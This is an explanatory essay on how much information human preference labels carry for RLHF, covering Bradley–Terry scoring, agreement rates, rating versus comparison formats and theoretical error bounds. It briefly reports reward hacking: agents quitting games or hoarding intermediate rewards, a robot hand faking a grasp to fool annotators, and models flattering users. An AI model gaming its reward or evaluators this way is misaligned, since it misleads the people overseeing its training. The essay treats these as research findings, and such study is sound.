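# The bandwidth bottleneck in eliciting human preferences for AI training

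## How human preferences reach a model, and what bandwidth means here

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their outputs. An annotator, a person paid or asked to judge outputs, reads two replies from a language model and marks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these judgments and uses them to change how the model replies. The standard procedure for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators work slowly, cost money and make mistakes, and the bandwidth bottleneck is the limit this puts on how much a model can learn from them about what people want.

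Reinforcement learning is older than the use of human feedback. A program tries things, receives a score after each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored high. Traditionally an engineer wrote the formula for the score, and a program could score well without doing what the engineer wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points, and others that piled up intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task. An automatic check is still the best way to judge some work, such as arithmetic or software that has to pass tests. Nobody has a formula for a kind tone or a good poem, so developers ask people to judge those.

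### One prompt, two poems

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives two commercial models the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." Answer A rhymes in couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the goldfish's heart. Answer B is looser, plays on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory, and has the goldfish looking forward to fresh flakes. The prompt has no correct answer. An annotator picks one of the two poems, and the recorded choice is a label. A label that ranks one of two outputs above the other is a pairwise comparison.

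The next steps follow the pattern OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. It then trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers from the model. The team split every ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons, which overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together and treated each as separate evidence, the model they were training on them memorised its examples and did worse on new ones. Keeping the comparisons from each ranking together fixed this.

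The reward model was a second network, trained to read a prompt and an answer and output a single number predicting how people would score the answer. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that no annotator had labelled, the reward model scored those answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalised the language model for drifting far from its starting point, because a reward model's scores become unreliable for outputs unlike the ones people judged.

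So the people who chose between the answers take no part in the final training. The reward model replaces them, and it reproduces what Ouyang and colleagues call "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". Even so, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. Any claim of a bottleneck has to account for how much a few tens of thousands of rankings achieved.

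### Turning choices into scores

Annotators supply choices, and the training algorithm needs scores. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write s(A) for the score of poem A and s(B) for the score of poem B. Then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores counts. Suppose the reward model gives poem A 1.2 and poem B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.449), or a 69% chance that the annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

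Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability. If the annotator picked A, which had a probability of 0.69, the penalty is 0.37. Picking B gives a penalty of 1.17 and moves the scores further. Adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

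Using the formula means assuming that when annotators split evenly between two answers, the answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that annotators may also split evenly when one answer is much better for a reason that takes effort to find, such as a factual error hidden in the other answer's fluent prose. The votes look the same whether a comparison is, in Xing's terms, "hard because close" or "hard because hidden".

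Xing also tested the formula on 15,001 votes between 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. If each model had a single score, the odds of A beating B and of B beating C would determine the odds of A beating C. About 4.2% of the variation in the odds did not fit this rule, compared with the average of about 2.5% expected from chance alone. The misfit is small but looks real, and it need not come from inattention, since pooling votes from different people and prompts can have the same effect. However, a close fit to the votes is not evidence that the votes match what people would want after a careful look.

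### Bits, and what a label is worth

Measuring bandwidth requires a unit of information. Shannon (1948), writing about telephones and telegraphs in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used the bit, which is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Less likely events give more information when they happen. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-eight event gives three bits.

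Entropy is the average of that quantity over everything that might happen. For a question with two answers, one of which has probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When two answers are equally likely, the entropy of the choice is H(0.5) = 1 bit. It falls to 0.47 bits if one answer has a 90% chance and to 0.08 bits at 99%, so a developer who pays for a highly predictable choice learns very little from it.

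Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is, not how useful it is. An annotator who flips a coin produces labels with one bit of entropy each, but those labels contain no information about what the annotator wants. Developers need mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which an answer reduces uncertainty about what the person wants. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, works out a simple case. If the person is equally likely to want either answer, and the label is wrong with probability δ whichever they want, the mutual information is 1 − H(δ). This is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits when one label in ten is wrong, and zero when half are wrong. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the label, so a choice between two outputs carries at most one bit.

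Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and a bit still measures information without regard to what it is about. A bit about whether a poem should rhyme counts the same as a bit about whether medical advice is safe. A planner who cares more about one has to account for that separately.

### The person as a channel

A person has to process all of this information. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats the annotator as a communication channel with two stages. The person first forms a judgment based on what they want, then records it as an answer. Limited attention and knowledge restrict the first stage, and Cao calls this limit cognitive capacity. Cao calls the limit on the second stage articulation capacity.

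Suppose two annotators are each choosing a poem to read to a six-year-old. The first, skimming at the end of a shift, misses that the child would enjoy the fresh flakes in poem B and be bored by the uplift in poem A, so information is lost in judging. The second notices everything and finds A slightly better for rhythm and B much better for humour, but the form has only two buttons, so this detail is lost in recording.

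A theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to chains like this. If the record depends on what the person wants only through their judgment, it cannot hold more information about those wants than the judgment does. Later stages can lose information about the target, which is what the developer intends the training to capture, but cannot add any. This is because learning the judgment in addition to the record cannot, on average, increase your uncertainty about the target, and once you know the judgment, the record provides no further information about the target.

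Suppose judgments are wrong 10% of the time and recording errors flip 5% of them. The label is wrong when exactly one of the two errors occurs, which happens 14% of the time (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05). The judgment carries 0.53 bits, and the label carries 0.42. If most of the loss comes from tired judging, a better form will recover little of it.

The theorem applies downstream too. Cleaning the labels, reweighting them or fitting a larger reward model to them can make better use of the information they contain but cannot add to it. However, the theorem covers only information that comes down the chain. A language model also has a prior, the probabilities it assigns before training on any labels, which it learned from an enormous quantity of text. This is probably why InstructGPT improved so much from so few rankings. The rankings were needed only to select a way of answering that the model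 could already more or less produce.

Errors along the chain can be noise, which averages out over many labels, or bias, which pushes labels in the same direction and so does not average out. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers often model feedback as a person's wishes plus random noise, and they give reasons to doubt this model. In one case they describe, annotators watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the annotators could not tell this apart from reaching for it. Adding more annotators who saw the same images would have increased confidence in the wrong answer without correcting it.

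### Three things people mean by bandwidth

People who complain about low bandwidth conflate bits per answer, cost per bit and accuracy. Any of the three can limit a project, and improving one may not improve the others.

The format of a question limits how many bits each answer can carry. Some of Anthropic's early annotators chose on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which allows up to three bits. But Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that developers still reduced those answers to a binary preference before training the reward model. The limit matters when annotators know more than the question format or the training method can capture. Written comments can carry far more information, though Casper and colleagues warn that imprecise wording and cultural differences make them hard to turn into rewards.

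Cost per bit is the price of an answer divided by the information it conveys, and an answer with a lower price can cost more per bit. If a snap judgment costs $1 and conveys 0.05 bits, while a careful one costs $5 and conveys 0.5 bits (invented figures), the snap judgment costs $20 per bit and the careful one $10. Real projects also have overheads that the price per label doesn't show. Lambert describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, in which the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. Cost is the tightest constraint where only scarce specialists can answer.

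Accuracy is how often labels match the target. It can be low even when the other two measures look good, and it differs from information. An annotator who always picks the worse of two poems has an accuracy of zero, yet each label conveys a full bit to a developer who knows about the habit and reverses the labels. A developer who does not know will train the model to prefer the worse poems. Ordinary fitting treats labels as correct, so counting bits will not reveal the harm from an unrecognised bias.

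Developers can seldom measure accuracy directly, because they have no record of the target to compare the labels with. They can measure the agreement rate, which is how often two annotators give the same item the same label. The rate was about 73% for the contractors who trained InstructGPT. This measure is useful, but annotators who share a bias will agree on wrong labels.

The people who built expert systems in the 1970s, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists, met a similar limit when they tried to get the knowledge out of the specialists' heads. For someone planning or auditing a collection of preferences today, the decisions come roughly in this order, though a bad answer late in the list can send the planner back to the top:

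1. How much can one answer convey, given the form of the question and the care people take over it?
2. How much information does the target require, and so how many answers?
3. Should people state general rules, or judge particular cases?
4. Whom should the developer ask, and should some people's answers count for more?
5. How many items can a person judge, and for how long, before the answers get worse?
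6. How should the budget divide between more questions, more people per question, and AI labellers, which are language models that produce labels in place of people?
7. Do the answers reflect preferences that people actually hold?
8. What should the developer do when people want different things?
9. What should the developer do when people cannot judge the work without help?

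## Measuring how much one answer conveys

Scarlett's formula converts an annotator's error rate into bits per comparison. Developers can seldom measure that rate directly, but under certain assumptions they can work it out from how often two people agree on the same pairs.

### From agreement to bits

Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and two annotators each pick it with probability a, independently of one another. They agree when both are right, which has probability a², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². The agreement rate c is therefore

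c = a² + (1 − a)²

and solving for the accuracy gives

a = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

If the better answer is equally likely to be either of the two, each label carries 1 − H(a) bits.

At the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured, 2c − 1 is 0.46, its square root is 0.68, and a is about 0.84. The entropy H(0.84) is 0.64, which leaves 0.36 bits per comparison. At 63% agreement, a is about 0.755 and a comparison carries 0.20 bits, so the ten-point drop in agreement removes nearly half the information.

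Many papers report Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If annotators choose each side about equally often, kappa equals 2c − 1, so an auditor can put it directly under the square root. The equation also has a second solution, 1 − a, because two people who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. Using the formula therefore requires assuming that annotators are right more than half the time.

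### Where the formula goes wrong

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published enough figures for a rough test of whether labeling errors are independent. Their annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other 72% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves 73%. If all errors were independent, the majority vote of three annotators would be right 92% of the time and would match a researcher 79% of the time. The team measured a 77% match, up from 72% for a single annotator. The small shortfall is what you would expect if annotators share some errors or find the same pairs difficult.

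Shared errors can distort the estimate far more than that. If everyone prefers a fluent but false answer in one pair out of ten, and overall agreement is still 73%, the true accuracy is 0.73 and a comparison carries 0.17 bits, less than half of what the formula gives.

The formula also treats every disagreement as a mistake. Two people who want different things can both answer without error and still disagree, in which case each label conveys a full bit about the person who gave it but less about the group. When the researchers on the summarisation project discussed comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%. This suggests that most of their disagreements were oversights, although people also give way to one another in discussion. I would not expect the same result for poems.

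An annotator's judgement conveys the full 1 − H(a) bits only when both outcomes are equally likely beforehand. If a developer's model already gives one answer a 90% chance of being better, an annotator with an accuracy of 0.84 adds 0.14 bits instead of 0.36. High agreement on easy pairs can therefore overstate how much information they add. The summarisation researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a machine's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained model. The formula gives 0.49 bits for the easy pairs and 0.23 for the hard ones, but a decent model could have guessed many of the easy results.

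An agreement rate that counts only firm choices also overstates how much an average comparison conveys, because it ignores ties. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. In *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), annotators who were given a neutral button pressed it for 31% of judgments about helpfulness and 44% of those about harmlessness.

### Agreement in real datasets

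The 63% figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, so the assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' accuracy would be 0.63 and each of their comparisons would carry only 0.05 bits.

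In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The team had deliberately paired good reports with each other, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. *TaP* (2025) reports higher agreement, nearly 80%, on 300 pairs of answers from two different language models.

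| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 72% | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who produced training labels | 73% | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who produced none | 77% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.755 | 0.20 |
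| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | almost 80% | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts with each other | 71% | 0.83 | 0.34 |

The tasks differ too much for these rates to show a trend, but people do not obviously agree more after six years of better models. A third of a bit per comparison is a reasonable starting guess for planning until a pilot with repeated pairs provides a better estimate.

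A model trained on the labels could in principle exceed the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues call a practical upper bound. When two annotators disagree, either of them may have erred, whereas a model that always picked the better report would disagree with an annotator only when the annotator erred. On the formula's assumptions, such a model would match one expert 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time. Lv and colleagues' own system matched the majority 66% of the time, so it had more room to improve than they suggest. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the contractors they learned from, about as well as another contractor would have.

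### From bits per answer to bits per second

He and colleagues timed 32 professional annotators over 4,200 judgments of short conversations. Excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds, a judgment took 56 to 57 seconds on average. At 0.36 bits per judgment, an annotator conveys 0.0064 bits per second, or about 23 bits an hour. The conversations came from the dataset of Bai and colleagues. If 0.20 bits is the better figure for that material, the rate falls to about 0.0035 bits per second.

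People can convey information far faster in other tasks. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. They count the different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second.

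To take finger speed out of the estimate, "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the example of people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the solver took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. The paper's other cases range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the limit.

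The typist, at 10 bits per second, conveys information about 1,500 times faster than the annotator. Mistakes explain little of this gap, since an annotator who made none would still convey only one bit every 56 seconds. The annotator has to read a conversation and two replies, and can then report only which reply was better. A preference also has no correct version to copy, as the typist's text does. The typist's rate is therefore not a target for a labelling project, but the gap suggests that people could tell a developer much more than this form of answer allows.

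### Ratings against comparisons

Psychologists were measuring the information in a single judgment by the 1950s. George Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard one tone at a time and identified it by number. The experimenters counted how often each tone received each number and computed the mutual information between tone and number. With only a few tones, people made almost no mistakes, so adding tones increased the information. Beyond about six tones, mistakes cancelled the gain, and the information levelled off at around 2.5 bits. Wendell Garner (1960), in *Rating Scales, Discriminability, and Information Transmission*, applied this approach to rating scales, where the useful number of points depends on how finely people can distinguish the things they are rating.

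By that standard, a seven-point rating could carry more than two bits, several times as much as a comparison. But unlike a tone, a poem has no correct number, so one annotator's 5 may be another's 7. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which they thought could provide more information per label, but they found it hard to tell how well the annotators were doing.

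In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model produced legal work at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 tasks. Practising lawyers scored some outputs against detailed lists of criteria and compared others in pairs. Comparisons recovered the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for scores, and took less than half as long. Treated as accuracies, those rates amount to 0.08 and 0.005 bits. The result depends on whether good lawyers would endorse the intended order, and a list of scores has the advantage of showing an auditor where a document fell short.

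Comparisons are not mathematically guaranteed to work better than ratings. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed a rater who exaggerates differences but keeps outputs in the right order on average. Comparisons had an advantage when ratings were much more distorted, but no provable advantage when bias and uncertainty were equally strong in both forms. A developer therefore has to find out which form distorts less for its task.

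The time saved by asking for comparisons instead of ratings also varies. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a small group of people took 27.3 seconds to rate a painting and 10.7 seconds to make a comparison. With eight people judging image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time, because a rating took only about ten seconds, much of it spent reading. Comparisons save time when choosing a number takes thought, but they don't shorten the reading.

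A compromise is to ask how much better the preferred answer is. The grade helps a developer decide which labels to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who had called an answer "slightly better" chose the same side again three days later only 17 times out of 29. But the grade can add little information about which answer is better. If half the pairs have 80% agreement and half have 65%, a grade that identifies which half a pair belongs to raises the average information per comparison from 0.34 to 0.36 bits. The grade may also convey the size of the preference, which this calculation leaves out. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels given with low confidence were less useful but still worth including in the training data.

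### More answers from one reading

Since reading takes so much of an annotator's time, it makes sense to collect more information from each reading, for example by asking the annotator to rank several answers. There are K! possible orders of K answers (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking carries at most log₂ K! bits. That is 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but it cannot convey 36 bits because some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already puts A above C. Multiplying 36 by 0.36 bits is also wrong, because one misjudged answer can put up to eight pairs in the wrong order. A ranking can still convey more than separate pairs for a similar amount of reading, since four separate pairs contain eight answers and can convey at most four bits.

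Another way to get more information from a pair is to ask several questions about it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found 61.7% agreement when crowdworkers gave one overall preference, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. By the formula, the overall question yields 0.18 bits, the helpfulness question 0.29 and the safety question 0.25. The two separate questions yield 0.54 bits together only if the information in their answers doesn't overlap, and the developer still has to decide how to trade helpfulness against safety.

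In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators choose some of the questions. Annotators watched two videos of a robot plating toast, named the qualities that mattered to them, such as speed or hygiene, and then judged the videos on each. The team collected about 1,477 labels from 295 pairs, or five per pair. Each label took a little over half as long as a single overall preference, so giving five labels for a pair took about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

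Across four real tasks, robots trained on these labels succeeded 75% of the time. Robots trained on overall preferences for the same number of pairs succeeded 33% of the time, and using several times as many overall preferences raised that only to 34%. Each method had 20 trials per task, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide. An overall preference between a robot that drops the toast and one that handles it with its gripper does not record the reason for the choice, and collecting more such preferences did not make up for that.

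With longer texts, each extra question adds relatively less time, though people differ greatly in pace. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators judged pairs of 500-word stories on six criteria. The fastest took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418, or about 18 to 70 seconds per criterion.

People can also compare whole groups. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a screen that arranges video clips of a simulated robot by similarity. The user picks two groups and says which is better, and the software turns that judgment into several pairwise preferences. Ten experts spent 21 minutes with this screen and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups. Measured against the simulator's known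 reward, 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs.

Not all of the extra preferences add information. In simulations with equal numbers of preferences, the robot learned less from groups chosen by an algorithm than from pairs. It learned slightly more from groups chosen by a simulated user who could explore the clips than from pairs, though the difference was not statistically significant. The method also relies on people taking in many clips at a glance, which they cannot do with long replies from a language model.

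### Edits, reasons and long comments

An edit shows a developer what was wrong with an answer. Writing one is hard work, so CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators only to mark the passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a training pair of a worse and a better version. Comparing two long answers took 419 seconds. Comparing them and adding marks and reasons took 455 seconds and produced about 10.4 training pairs instead of one.

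The team warns against simply counting pairs, which would suggest a tenfold gain for 9% more time. In a test with human judges, the model trained on the rewrites scored 1634 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and the model trained on plain comparisons scored 1465, which means the first would win about 73% of the time. When the team discarded most of the rewrites to equalise the number of pairs, the score was still 1620, so nearly all the benefit came from the information about what to fix. Some of that information came from the model, which had to work out how to repair each passage.

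Spoken reasons take much longer to collect. After making their judgments, the annotators in *PersonaJudge* watched a replay of their own screen and explained their thinking aloud, which took 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item. The team then gave language models a few of a person's past judgments and asked them to predict that person's other choices. Including the spoken reasons raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. The annotators could have judged about five more items in the time it took to explain one, although increasing the number of examples from four to eight also barely improved accuracy in this experiment. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the explanations.

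Five minutes of speech contains a great many bits. At the 13 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for a spoken presentation, it comes to almost 4,000. What matters to the developer is the mutual information between the comment C and what the person wants, W:

I(C; W) = H(C) − H(C | W)

The last term measures how much comments still vary once you know what the person wants, and for ordinary speech it is very large. Someone who chose the second goldfish poem for its humour might say the flakes were funny, say the first poem was too solemn, or talk for three minutes about a childhood pet. If there were eight equally likely reasons for the choice, identifying the reason would convey three bits, whichever of these comments the person made. The checklist that CH-Wang and colleagues used has 19 kinds of fault, so naming one conveys at most 4.2 bits, plus whatever the position of the marked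 passage adds.

A record can contain many bits and still make predictions worse. He and colleagues also logged every click, scroll and mouse movement during the judgments, which took none of the annotators' time. Adding these logs to the examples lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 45.7% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 49.2% for helpfulness. Nobody has compared ticked reasons with spoken ones on the same items, but ticked reasons seem the better kind to collect first. Ticking them took only 36 seconds because the annotators had just done the reading, while the spoken explanations required them to go back over it.

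## Estimating how much information the target requires

To convert a rate of a third of a bit per comparison into a number of labels, a planner also needs to know how many bits separate the model from the target. That depends on how many targets are possible and how much information the model already contains about which are likely.

### Counting the possible targets

Suppose a publisher wants a model to write children's poems in its house style, and the style consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to rhyme and whether a pet may die. These choices allow 2²⁰ possible styles, or about a million, and all are equally likely to a developer who has no idea which way any choice goes. Identifying one of M equally likely targets takes log₂ M bits, so identifying the house style takes 20 bits. An annotator who never made mistakes could supply them in 20 answers, one for each choice.

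At 0.36 bits per comparison, 20 bits take at least 56 answers (20 / 0.36 = 55.6). To come close to this minimum, each question has to split the remaining styles into two equally likely halves, and the developer has to combine the answers so that later ones correct earlier mistakes. A cruder plan is to ask about each choice several times and take the majority answer. If annotators are right 84% of the time and err independently, 13 answers per choice give a 96% chance of getting all 20 choices right. That comes to 260 answers, more than four times the minimum.

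A good prior reduces the number of answers needed to convey a common preference but increases the number needed for an unusual one. Suppose the model has read many children's poems, gives one style a 90% chance of being the right one, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest. The uncertainty falls from 20 bits to about 2.5, and the minimum falls to seven answers on average. But if the publisher wants one of the unlikely styles, identifying it takes about 23 bits, or 65 answers, because the answers must also outweigh the model's initial expectation.

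M is unknown because nobody can list the possible targets for a general-purpose assistant. A planner can still calculate the most information a dataset could provide about the target. A hundred thousand comparisons at 0.36 bits each carry at most 36,000 bits, which is about 7,000 words at the one bit per character that Zheng and Meister used for English. If explaining to the model what the developer wants, beyond what it already knows, would take far more than 7,000 words, then 100,000 comparisons are too few.

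### Nine hundred answers for a backflip

One early experiment had a target simple enough to check this kind of estimate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. The researchers compared 900 pairs of clips themselves in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

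*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the work, describes the 900 two-way choices as 900 bits of feedback, which is the most they could carry. The training algorithm assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes 5% of answers wrong. At that error rate, each answer carries 0.71 bits, or about 640 bits in total. The true figure is probably lower, because the reward model could have predicted some of the answers.

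The post also describes a reward formula for the backflip that the team spent two hours writing by hand. It fits in six lines of code, or about 200 characters. If each character were chosen at random from the 95 on a keyboard, the code would contain about 1,300 bits, but real code is much more predictable and so contains fewer. The robot trained on the formula did a backflip, though less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons. So a backflip probably takes some hundreds of bits to specify, which is about what the comparisons could supply. The programmers had the advantage of knowing which of the robot's sensors measured height and rotation, which the reward model had to learn from the answers.

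Other targets took more. In eight simulated robot tasks, around 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true score, although on some tasks people's answers were only half as efficient as answers computed from that score. The team collected 5,500 labels for each Atari game, with mixed results. On Qbert, the program trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to follow.

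The timing of the questions mattered as well as their number. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, computing the answers from the true score to rule out human error. On the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Early clips show a player that can barely hit the ball, so a dataset of comparisons between them can contain enough bits in total but reveal little about how a competent player should behave.

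### A bound that more labels cannot lower

Cao argues that some error will remain however many labels a developer buys. An annotator's total capacity C can't exceed either their cognitive capacity, which limits judging, or their articulation capacity, which limits recording. Cao combines this bound with Fano's inequality, a standard result that gives the minimum error rate for a given amount of missing information.

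The inequality follows from counting. Before any answer, the learner lacks log₂ M bits about which target is right. An answer supplies at most C bits, so at least log₂ M − C are still missing. Now suppose the learner guesses, and is wrong with probability P. Someone who knew the truth could supply the missing information by first telling the learner whether the guess was right, which takes at most one bit, and then, if it was wrong, naming the right target, which takes at most log₂ M bits. On average that comes to no more than 1 + P log₂ M bits, and this has to cover everything that was missing. Rearranging gives

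P ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

This is the simplest case, in which every wrong guess does the same harm. Cao's full version multiplies the right-hand side by the size of the harm and replaces negative values with zero.

The formula does not include the number of labels. Cao concludes that for a fixed target complexity and channel capacity, more labels cannot bring the error below the bound, and that a more complex set of values needs a channel with more capacity. Cao also suggests that once a model has extracted all the useful information, further training fits it to quirks in how people answer, which may help explain why models flatter their users.

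For the publisher's million styles and one comparison at 0.36 bits, the formula gives 1 − 1.36/20, or about 0.93. That is correct and unsurprising, since a learner picking one style out of a million after a single answer will nearly always be wrong. But if the same bound held after any number of answers, nobody could teach a model a house style through comparisons.

The bound stays fixed because, in Cao's setup, the learner has to act after seeing one answer and its context, and each new sample comes with a freshly drawn target. It is as if a million strangers, each with their own style, answered one question each. The earlier strangers' answers do not help the learner guess the next stranger's style, so collecting more answers does not lower the error.

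The publisher wants the same style on every prompt, so every answer is about the same fixed target. If annotators' errors are independent, n answers can carry up to nC bits, and the bound becomes 1 − (nC + 1) / log₂ M.

| Answers about the same target | Most they can carry | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 bits | 0.93 |
| 10 | 3.6 bits | 0.77 |
| 30 | 10.8 bits | 0.41 |
| 53 | 19.1 bits | 0 |
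| 100 | 36 bits | 0 |

With 53 or more answers, the bound no longer rules out a perfect result, but it doesn't guarantee one either. For example, a hundred answers about whether to rhyme provide at most one bit in total, so the error rate is still at least 0.9.

Cao's theorem therefore applies to a product that has to guess each new user's taste from a single click, but not to a company training one assistant to follow one policy. An auditor should not accept the theorem as an explanation for why such a company's model stopped improving.

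Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) reach a more hopeful result for a fixed target in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true score of an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights scales as √(d/n). Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the error, and a target with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

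This measures error only on the kinds of comparison in the dataset. Zhu and colleagues also show that, however large the dataset, a model that always picks the answer with the highest estimated score can perform much worse than the best possible model. If the dataset contains few comparisons involving some kind of answer, that answer's estimated score may be much too high, which leads the model to choose it. They address this by lowering the scores of answers that the data covers poorly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which has a similar effect.

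### When labels favour the wrong answer

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) claims that a minimum error remains even with unlimited labels about a fixed target. The paper attributes this error floor to noise in the labels, distorted preferences, and the loss of meaning when people put what they want into words. It derives the floor separately from six branches of theory.

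The main theorem rests on three assumptions: everything the model learns about the target comes through people, training finds the model that best fits their labels, and that best fit falls short of the best possible performance on the target by some amount greater than zero. The theorem concludes that the trained model falls short by at least that amount, but the third assumption already contains this conclusion. If annotators reliably prefer flowery poems and the publisher wants plain ones, even unlimited labels will produce a model that writes flowery poems. The publisher cannot use the theorem to find out whether its annotators have this bias. The version of the theorem based on PAC-Bayes theory, which deals with how well a model will do on new data, also assumes its shortfall.

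Another of the six derivations is meant to prove the gap but fails. According to it, if people overrate some outputs more than others, training on their judgments must lead to a worse choice. Suppose poem A is worth 2 points and poem B is worth 1, and annotators add a point for rhyme, which only A has. They score the poems 3 and 1 and still choose A, so the bias does no harm. Bias lowers quality only when it changes which output scores highest. Random noise need not create a floor either, since it averages out over enough labels.

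The derivation from causal inference identifies a real limit. If people would give the same labels whichever of two answers were correct, no number of labels can show which one is correct. Casper and colleagues describe an example in which a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. A second camera angle would have helped. Rodriguez Dominguez similarly concludes that signals from outside the human channel, such as the result of running a program to see whether it works, can lower or remove the floor.

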